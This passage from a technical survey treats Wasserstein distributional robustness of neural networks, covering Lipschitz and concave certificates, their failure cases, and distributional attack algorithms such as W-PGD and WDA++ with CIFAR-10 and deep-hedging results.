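The second loss is steep only between 1 and 2. It never exceeds half the distance from the data point, so no attack can gain more than ½ per unit of distance. Le and colleagues give a separate counterexample that also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a true slope of ½.

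In the third row, the adversary succeeds by switching off the neuron that supports the correct class. The attack gains at the full rate until the neuron is off, after which further movement has no effect. V doesn't include this gain because it covers only gains that continue forever. In the running example, the margin rises in both unbounded directions, so V is negative and the lower bound is weaker than the one obtained by leaving the data unchanged.

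When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, every cell within the allowed range is bounded, so there are no unbounded directions and the lower bound doesn't apply.

### When the two constants agree

Le and colleagues give a sufficient condition for U = V. A cell where the Jacobian norm is largest must extend infinitely in the direction that most quickly changes the gap between the scores of two classes that attain V.

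The proof also assumes that the difference between those two scores is the combination of scores for which the Jacobian attains its norm. This can fail even for a network with only one cell. Suppose the scores are x and 2x. In the largest-coordinate norm, a unit change in x changes the scores by 1 and 2, so U is 3. But it changes the gap between them by only 1, so V is 1. The constants differ by a factor of three even though the condition on the direction holds, since the cell is the whole line and contains every direction. The true rate is 1, because both losses are convex in x.

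This part of the gap is easy to remove. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so we can replace the norm of the whole Jacobian with the largest dual norm of the difference between two of its rows. With ten classes, this requires 45 comparisons per cell. In the example, it lowers the upper constant from 3 to 1. This change does not close the gaps in the last three rows of the table, where moving in the direction that raises the loss fastest eventually leads out of the steepest cell.

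The characterisation is therefore exact only under conditions that many networks do not meet. Whether it is tractable depends on how hard the masks are to search.

### Searching all the masks

A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable masks, although many may not correspond to any input. The running example has 64 masks, but only five have a cell with interior points, one for each region. For larger networks, listing the masks is as infeasible as listing the regions.

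The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest constant that works on a given set. Computing it exactly, as Jordan and Dimakis set out to do, amounts to finding the steepest cell that meets the set. A mixed-integer program can do this without listing all the cells. It starts from the verification program, in which a binary variable s records whether a neuron is on, and adds variables for the gradient. Working backwards from the output, it multiplies the gradient v that reaches each neuron by s. If |v| is at most B, the product q = sv satisfies

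−Bs ≤ q ≤ Bs and v − B(1 − s) ≤ q ≤ v + B(1 − s).

These inequalities force q = 0 when s = 0 and q = v when s = 1, so they describe the product exactly. The program then maximises the dual norm of the gradient at the input.

At a kink, the constraints can allow combinations of neuron states that give the wrong slope. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but at x = 0 the constraints allow one neuron to be on and the other off, which gives a slope of 1. An exact method has to exclude such combinations, because they don't occur in any cell with interior points.

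Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the local Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor on all networks. The proof uses the 3-SAT network from the discussion of min-max conversion. On the unit cube, its margin g is at least ½ everywhere if no assignment satisfies the clauses, and −½ at some corner otherwise. Adding one more neuron makes the output ReLU(−g). If no assignment satisfies the clauses, this output is zero throughout the cube, and so is its Lipschitz constant. If some assignment does, the output is ½ at a corner and 0 at the centre, where g is at least 1, so the constant is positive. An approximation within any fixed factor would distinguish zero from a positive number, and so would determine whether the clauses can be satisfied.

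A transport budget also requires a larger search than a pointwise attack does. With a finite order, the adversary may move some probability a long way, so the constant must hold on the whole set of valid inputs. Far more neurons can change state across that set than in a small ball around one image.

### Smooth networks

Le and colleagues also state bounds for differentiable networks, whose slopes change gradually. For transformers, the upper constant comes from multiplying the bounds on successive layers. A residual block adds its input to the output of an inner function, so its constant is at most 1 plus that of the inner function. Twelve such blocks with inner constants of 1 give a factor of 2¹², or 4,096.

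The lower bound has a more serious problem. Its proof defines the lower constant as the highest rate of change of the loss at any point, then reuses the argument from the ReLU case. That argument requires the loss to keep changing at this rate indefinitely in some direction. An unbounded cell guarantees this in a ReLU network, but smooth networks do not have such cells in general.

A smoothed version of the second loss in the table is a counterexample. Replace ReLU(z) with the softplus function

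σ(z) = log(1 + e^(20z)) / 20,

which is nearly zero for negative z and nearly z for positive z. The loss is now σ(x − 1) − ½σ(x − 2). At x = 1.5 its slope is about 0.9999, so the stated lower bound would let the adversary gain at least 0.9999ρ. For a data point at 0, however, the loss rises by at most half the distance moved, just as before, and no distribution can gain more than ½ρ. To use the steep stretch between 1 and 2, probability first has to cross the flat stretch between 0 and 1, and that distance also counts against the budget.

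### Replacing the straight line with a concave curve

A concave certificate takes the flat stretches into account. Let φ(t) be the largest increase in loss that the adversary can cause by moving any one data point by at most t, and let φ̄ be the smallest concave function that is never below φ. If T is the distance that a randomly chosen bit of probability travels under a transport plan, then

expected increase in loss ≤ E[φ(T)] ≤ E[φ̄(T)] ≤ φ̄(E[T]) ≤ φ̄(ρ).

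The third step is Jensen's inequality for a concave function, and the last holds because φ̄ never decreases. A Lipschitz certificate uses the line Lt, which is also concave and never below φ, so the concave certificate is at least as tight.

For the data point −0.25 of the running example, on the interval from −1.5 to 1, φ(t) equals t up to t = 0.75, stays at 0.75 until t = 0.875, and then rises as 2t − 1 to 1.5 at t = 1.25. The smallest concave function above φ is the line 1.2t up to t = 1.25. With ρ = 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 0.6, so the expected margin is at least 0.65, which is the exact value for order 1. The slope 1.2 is also the optimal dual multiplier on movement.

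The method also works for discontinuous losses, which have no Lipschitz constant. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, φ jumps from 0 to 1 at r, the distance to the nearest error, and φ̄(ρ) is ρ/r for budgets up to r. With r = 1.125 and ρ = 0.5, φ̄(ρ) is 44.4 per cent, the worst-case error rate found earlier.

With several data points, a single curve can be too pessimistic because it assigns every point the growth of the most vulnerable one. If we add a second data point at 1, where the loss is already at its maximum on the interval, and set ρ to 1, the adversary can raise the first point's loss by 1.5 but cannot raise the second's. The average increase is 0.75, but φ̄(1) is 1.2. Giving each data point its own curve, and allocating the budget where the curves are steepest, recovers the exact order-1 value.

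For a deep network, computing each value of φ means solving a certification problem. A verifier can supply upper bounds at a few distances, and since φ never decreases, a bound at one distance also holds at all shorter ones. Near zero, the bound has to come from a local Lipschitz constant instead, because the curve must start at zero. These bounds limit how tight the certificate can be.

### Shallow networks with fixed masks

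Another approach is to choose a network for which the worst case has a formula. A shallow convex network has one hidden layer, and its designer chooses the masks before training. The word "convex" refers to the training problem, and the margin need not be a convex function of the input. With M neurons, the margin is

g(x) = Σ_i c_i m_i(x) (w_i · x),

where each sign c_i is 1 or −1, and m_i(x) is 1 on one side of a fixed hyperplane and 0 on the other. Write the M vectors m_i(x)x one after another as a single long vector z. The margin is then linear in z for fixed weights, and linear in the weights for fixed z.

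Suppose the loss is the hinge loss max{0, 1 − g} and an adversary can move z anywhere within an order-1 budget ρ. Because the loss is convex in z and the space is unbounded, the worst-case loss is exactly the average loss plus ρ times the dual norm of the full weight vector. This sum is convex in the weights, so training against the worst case is a convex program.

An adversary who changes x cannot change its M copies independently, but can cross a hyperplane and switch a mask. The formula still gives an upper bound for the ReLU network with margin Σ_i c_i ReLU(w_i · x) if, at every training point, the mask of neuron i is on when w_i · x is positive and off when it is negative. These conditions are linear in the weights and can be imposed during training. When they hold, both networks have the same average loss. For the largest-coordinate norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights,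 which is at least the Lipschitz constant of the ReLU network.

The sum of the absolute weights can exceed the Lipschitz constant, though. The function |x + 1|, written as ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), has two weights of absolute value 1, which add up to 2, while its Lipschitz constant is 1. The method also does not extend directly to deeper networks, because their outputs depend on products of weights from different layers and training is no longer a convex program.

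### A low loss is not a low error rate

Even the exact worst-case loss can be a poor guide to how many errors an adversary can cause. In the third version of the preprint, Le and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by worst-case expected loss always agrees with ranking them by worst-case error rate only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss, which counts errors, plus a constant that may depend on the label. For cross-entropy and other common losses, they construct cases in which a classifier with no errors under attack has a higher worst-case loss than one with an error rate close to 100 per cent.

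A classifier can have a lower worst-case loss than another and still make more errors. With two classes, a classifier whose margin is 0.01 on every input makes no errors, and its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−0.01)), or about 0.688. If a second classifier misclassifies 99 of 100 images with a margin of −0.001 and classifies the last one correctly with near certainty, its average loss is about 0.687. The second classifier also has the lower worst-case loss if its margin is nowhere below −0.001 and the last image is too far from any low-margin input for the adversary to move much of that image's probability there.

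A Lipschitz constant can bound the error rate without using the expected loss. If the margin g has Lipschitz constant L, a data point x̂_k with a positive margin is at least g(x̂_k)/L from the nearest error. Using these distances in the greedy calculation for the worst-case error rate gives an upper bound. In the running example the distance is at least 1.25/2 = 0.625, so for ρ = 0.5 and order 1 the error rate is at most 80 per cent. The true distance is 1.125 and the true worst case is 44.4 per cent.

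## Attacks that approximate the worst-case distribution

Any distribution in the ambiguity set gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected loss, just as any input in the attack set gives an upper bound on the smallest margin. To find a bad distribution, an attack can move a share s_k of each data point x̂_k to a new location x_k and leave the rest in place. The average cost of this plan is

(1/N) Σ_k s_k ‖x_k − x̂_k‖^p.

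The Wasserstein distance is based on the transport plan with the lowest cost, so the distribution produced by the attack lies in the ball of radius ρ if this cost is at most ρ^p. When the attack aims to cause errors, the network's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst-case distribution, so it does not certify robustness.

### Gradient ascent with a fixed price

The dual problem charges the adversary a price γ per unit of transport cost and searches for the best γ. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fixed γ in advance. With order 2 and Euclidean distance, the attack then moves each data point separately, using gradient ascent on

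ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x̂_k‖².

Gradient ascent finds the maximum of this function if the loss ℓ is smooth and γ is large enough. Smooth means that the gradient of ℓ differs between two inputs by at most β times the distance between them. The loss therefore curves upwards at a rate of at most β in any direction, while the penalty term curves downwards at a rate of 2γ. If 2γ is greater than β, the function is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, and each step shrinks the distance to the peak by a constant factor.

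Let x_k* be the peak for data point k, and let ρ̂² be the average squared distance that the points move. For every distribution within ρ̂ of the data, the dual bound limits the expected loss to

γρ̂² + (1/N) Σ_k ( ℓ(x_k*) − γ‖x_k* − x̂_k‖² ) = (1/N) Σ_k ℓ(x_k*).

The right-hand side is the loss that the attack achieves, so the attack is optimal for the radius ρ̂. Replacing ρ̂² by ρ² in the first term gives an upper bound for any other radius ρ. The method therefore provides a certificate as well as an attack when the loss is smooth.

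This guarantee covers only short moves. At an interior peak, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ times the displacement. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, no point moves further than L/(2γ), which is less than L/β. For example, if the loss is the softplus function log(1 + e^(20z))/20, then L = 1 and β = 5, so points move by less than 0.2. A softplus that follows the ReLU more closely has a larger β, so this limit is even smaller.

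For a ReLU network, no finite β exists, because the slope jumps at a kink. In the running example, the loss −g has a valley at x = 1/12, and gradient ascent from the data point −0.25 goes left, away from it. With γ = 0.5 the ascent stops at −1, where g(x) + γ(x + 0.25)² is about 0.78. The true minimum of this expression is about 0.53, at x = 1. Using the value at −1 in the dual with ρ = 1.25 would give

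0.78125 − 0.5 · 1.25² = 0

as a lower bound on the expected margin. That bound is false, since the adversary can move the whole data point to 1, where the margin is −0.25.

Raising γ to 1 fixes this data point but not every other one. For any γ above 2, ascent goes the wrong way from every data point less than 1/(4γ) to the left of the kink. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner maximisation is NP-hard for ReLU networks and recommend smooth activations, such as the exponential linear unit, which replaces a negative input z by e^z − 1. On a ReLU network, ascent still produces a valid attack, and therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but no certificate.

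Each step of training with the attack samples a data point, moves it by gradient ascent, and updates the network's parameters using the moved point. Training this way took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

Fixing γ also means one can't choose the radius directly. In the running example, the best destination jumps from a distance of 0.67 to 1.25 as γ falls past about 0.745, so no γ gives a radius of 1 unless the adversary splits the data point.

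### The best step for a small budget

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, fix the radius instead and approximate the worst case for small ρ. Let n_k be the dual norm of the loss gradient at x̂_k. Moving this point a short distance t_k in the steepest direction raises its loss by about n_k t_k. The adversary's problem is then to

maximise (1/N) Σ_k n_k t_k subject to (1/N) Σ_k t_k^p ≤ ρ^p.

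For an order p above 1, let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and let

Υ = ( (1/N) Σ_k n_k^q )^(1/q).

Hölder's inequality shows that the average gain is at most ρΥ. The adversary achieves this by choosing

t_k = ρ (n_k/Υ)^(q−1).

The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss plus ρΥ, with an error that vanishes faster than ρ.

With order 2, q is also 2, and each point moves in proportion to its gradient norm. For two images with gradient norms 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.1, the best moves are about 0.045 and 0.134, which give an average gain of 0.224. Moving both images by 0.1 gives an average of 0.2.

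With order infinity, q is 1, the exponent q − 1 is zero, and every point moves by exactly ρ. If distance means the largest change in any pixel, the steepest direction changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The step is then

x̂_k + ρ sign(∇ℓ(x̂_k)),

which is the fast gradient sign method, a pointwise attack that Goodfellow and co-workers published in 2015.

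The expansion does not hold in general for order 1, where moving a small share of the probability mass a long way can raise the expected loss more than short moves do. In the running example, the loss gradient at −0.25 has norm 1, but the worst-case loss rises at the rate of 1.2 found earlier.

At larger radii, the expansion can fail for any order. In the running example, with order 2 and ρ = 1.25, it predicts a margin of 0. A single step of this length reaches −1.5, where the margin is 1, while the worst-case margin is −0.25. Only evaluating the network at the moved points gives a valid bound, because the predicted value is neither a certificate nor the result of an attack.

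Repeating the step with a smaller step size gives W-PGD, a distributional version of projected gradient descent. After each step, the algorithm pairs every image with its own altered copy and computes the average transport cost. If this exceeds the limit, the algorithm shrinks all the displacements by the same factor.

An attack that aims to cause errors also needs a suitable loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image has crossed into the wrong class, so an attack that uses it can waste shared budget on images that the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a rectified loss that becomes constant once an image is misclassified. They tested this on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs. For a radius of 8/255 in the largest-pixel norm,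 the average accuracies were:

| Attack | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | infinity | 57.66% |
| W-PGD with cross-entropy | 2 | 61.32% |
| W-PGD with the unrectified loss | 2 | 79.00% |
| W-PGD with the rectified loss | 2 | 45.46% |

The ball of order 2 contains every pointwise attack of the same radius, so the worst-case accuracy for order 2 can't exceed the 57.66 per cent that AutoAttack found. The higher results of 61.32 and 79.00 per cent therefore come from searches that missed the worst case. Without the fourth row or the pointwise result for comparison, these results might have looked like evidence of robustness.

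Bai and colleagues also used the expansion to estimate accuracy under attack without running a full attack. They estimated the largest possible drop in accuracy by dividing the predicted rise in average loss by the gap in average loss between misclassified and correctly classified images. For the largest architecture, the calculation took 1.46 seconds per 100 images, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. The team calls the results certified bounds, but they are valid only up to an error term of unknown size. At a radius of 8/255, the supposed lower bound for some networks was higher than the accuracy that AutoAttack had measured. The team attributes this to the linear expansion underestimating the loss at that radius.

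### Attacks on price paths

The same step works for data other than images. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) attacks networks that manage financial risk. A trader who has sold an option can offset possible losses by trading the underlying asset. Deep hedging trains a network on simulated price paths to decide how much of the asset to hold on each date. The adversary changes the distribution of price paths, and the distance between two paths is the largest price difference on any date.

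The team built a version of W-PGD and a second attack, the budget attack, which represents each path's displacement as a budget times a direction and updates the two separately. They tested both on a network trained with the Heston model, in which the price's volatility also varies randomly. The hedging loss without an attack was 1.928. When the budget attack changed only the prices, the loss rose to 2.447 at a radius of 0.1 and to 8.075 at a radius of 0.5. W-PGD raised the loss to 7.541 at the larger radius.

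These losses are again only lower bounds on the worst case. At radius 0.5, the budget attack reached a loss of 8.075 when it could change only the prices, but 7.739 when it could also change the variance path. The second attack could have matched the first by leaving the variance unchanged, so its search missed a stronger attack.

Even an imperfect attack can be useful in training. With 5,000 training paths, adding attacked copies of prices and variances reduced the average hedging loss on new paths from 6.21 to 2.86. The advantage nearly disappeared with 100,000 paths, when both methods had losses of about 1.95. In a test on the share prices of five companies from March 2020, adversarial training improved the result for all five when the simulated training data used fixed model parameters, and for three when the parameters varied. This test used only one price path per company, so it is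 weak evidence about performance in other periods.

### Splitting data points and choosing which to move

W-PGD moves all of a data point's probability to the same place. Le and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein Distributional Attack (WDA), which leaves a share 1 − 1/κ of the probability at the original point and moves the remaining 1/κ to an attacked copy. The copy can be up to κ^(1/p) ρ away, where ρ is the radius and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. With κ = 2 and a radius of 8/255, half of each image's probability can move by up to 16/255 under order 1, or about 11.3/255 under order 2. With κ = 1, WDA is a pointwise attack.

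To find the attacked copy, WDA repeats the following steps:

1. For each wrong class, compute the gradient of its score minus the correct class's score.
2. Take a step in the direction that raises this difference fastest, and move the result back into the permitted ball if it has left.
3. Continue from the candidate with the largest difference.

In the experiments, WDA compared all the wrong classes for ten steps, then kept the most promising one until it had taken 20 steps in total.

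WDA++ also determines how the budget is divided between images. It first moves each image, with no limit on distance, until the network misclassifies it. Ten rounds of bisection between the last correct point and the first misclassified one then locate the error more precisely. WDA++ allocates the budget first to the images with the shortest distances to an error, as in the greedy calculation of the worst-case error rate. Because the distances come from successful attacks, the result is a lower bound on that rate.

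The table shows the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network, a large residual network from 2024, at radius 8/255:

| Attack | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.68% |
| AutoAttack | infinity | 73.71% |
| WDA, κ = 1 | infinity | 74.05% |
| WDA, κ = 2 | 2 | 77.09% |
| W-PGD | 2 | 58.71% |
| WDA++ | 2 | 46.46% |
| WDA, κ = 2 | 1 | 65.25% |
| WDA++ | 1 | 32.90% |

The drop from 73.71 to 32.90 per cent comes partly from giving the adversary a larger ambiguity set and partly from searching that set better. WDA did slightly worse than AutoAttack in the pointwise setting, so WDA's way of choosing directions does not explain the drop. Under order 2, W-PGD and WDA++ search the same set, and WDA++ lowers the accuracy by 12 points more than W-PGD does. Switching WDA++ from order 2 to order 1 enlarges the set and lowers the accuracy by another 14 points.

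The table shows that a network can be much less accurate when the adversary may perturb some images by more than 8/255 if it perturbs others less. Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks such as AutoAttack greatly overestimate robustness, but the table doesn't support this for robustness to pointwise attacks, which is what AutoAttack is meant to measure.

Splitting images also contributes little to the gain from WDA++. With κ = 2, half of every correctly classified image stays in place, so the accuracy can't fall below 46.84 per cent, however good the search is. Under order 2, this fixed split was even less effective than the pointwise attack. WDA++ moves the nearest images completely and splits at most one, when the budget runs out. Its advantage over W-PGD comes from how it allocates the budget. W-PGD shrinks all displacements by the same factor, which can pull images that have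 just crossed into the wrong class back into the correct one.

The order-1 result does not depend mainly on replacing images with completely different ones. WDA++ changed the classification of about 61 per cent of the images from correct to wrong. Since the average movement over all images was at most 8/255, these images moved by at most about 13/255 on average.

As printed, however, neither algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the code doesn't either, some of the attacked copies are not valid images, and the measured accuracy could be lower than any attack on valid images could make it.

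A network that does better against pointwise attacks may do worse against distributional ones. The network in the table was more accurate under AutoAttack than another CIFAR-10 network in the same comparison, which had an accuracy of 63.89 per cent, but it was less accurate under WDA++ with order 1, at 32.90 per cent compared with 36.27 per cent. Accuracy under a pointwise attack depends on how many images have an error within 8/255, whereas accuracy under WDA++ with order 1 also depends on how far away the other errors are. Both WDA++ accuracies are upper bounds, so a better search could reverse their ranking.

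### Samples that are hard for every classifier

The attacks described so far target a network with fixed parameters. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) instead studies a game in which the decision maker chooses the classifier and nature chooses the distribution. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

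Nature's best response maximises the loss of one given classifier. Its equilibrium strategy must also leave the decision maker with no better classifier to switch to. For example, suppose the decision maker chooses a number θ between −1 and 1, nature chooses a distribution on the values z = −1 and z = 1, and the loss is θz. The robust choice is θ = 0. Every distribution then gives an expected loss of zero, so every distribution is a best response. But if nature always chose z = 1, the decision maker could switch to θ = −1 and reduce the loss to −1. The only distribution in equilibrium with θ = 0 gives the two values equal probability.

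Nature's equilibrium strategy solves the problem with minimum and maximum interchanged:

maximise over Q in the ball: min over θ of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

Shafiee and colleagues show that this problem reduces to a finite convex program under the same conditions that make the original DRO problem convex. They computed nature's best response and its equilibrium strategy for an image classification task. Images from the best response could deceive only the algorithm, while images from the equilibrium strategy could also deceive a human. This may be because a best response can exploit peculiarities of one classifier, whereas an equilibrium distribution has to be difficult for every classifier the decision maker could choose.

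The method requires a loss that is convex in the classifier's parameters, so it cannot be used to train a deep network. One can still test a deep network on equilibrium samples computed for a simpler classifier. Since the distribution of these samples lies in the ball, the network's average loss on them is a lower bound on its worst-case loss, though possibly a weak one.

### Learning a map to the worst case

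Gradient ascent has to start again for every new input. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a second network T to do the moving, so that T(x) is the attacked version of x. For a fixed classifier and a fixed price γ, the goal is to maximise the average of

ℓ(T(x)) − γ‖T(x) − x‖².

If the reference distribution has a density, restricting the adversary to such maps does not lower the optimal value of this penalised problem. For a finite data set, a map cannot split a data point's probability mass between several locations, which can lower the optimal value when the adversary has a fixed budget.

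The algorithm keeps a moving copy of each training point. In each round it takes one ascent step on a batch of copies, one descent step on the classifier, and one step that trains T to map the original points to their current copies, so T's training starts before the copies reach their final positions. In a regression test with 200 points in two dimensions, the algorithm needed 751 rounds of gradient evaluations, compared with 1,078 for a method that solved the inner maximisation in every round.

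The convergence theorems assume a smooth loss and further conditions that depend on the version of the algorithm. They guarantee that the algorithm reaches a point where all the gradients are at most ε in size after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². The guarantee also holds when the penalty is too small for the concavity argument of Sinha and colleagues. But gradients can be small at a poor local solution, so convergence does not show that the algorithm has found the worst-case distribution.

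Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 handwritten digits and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Another network first compressed each digit to 32 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 256, and T moved these codes rather than the pixels. When they applied T to unseen test images, the decoded results changed gradually towards other classes, and the original classifier mislabelled the examples shown.

Applying such a map to the test set and measuring the average loss and average movement gives a lower bound for a given classifier. The bound holds for any radius that allows this movement. The radius here measures distances between codes, so it can't be compared with a pixel budget such as 8/255.
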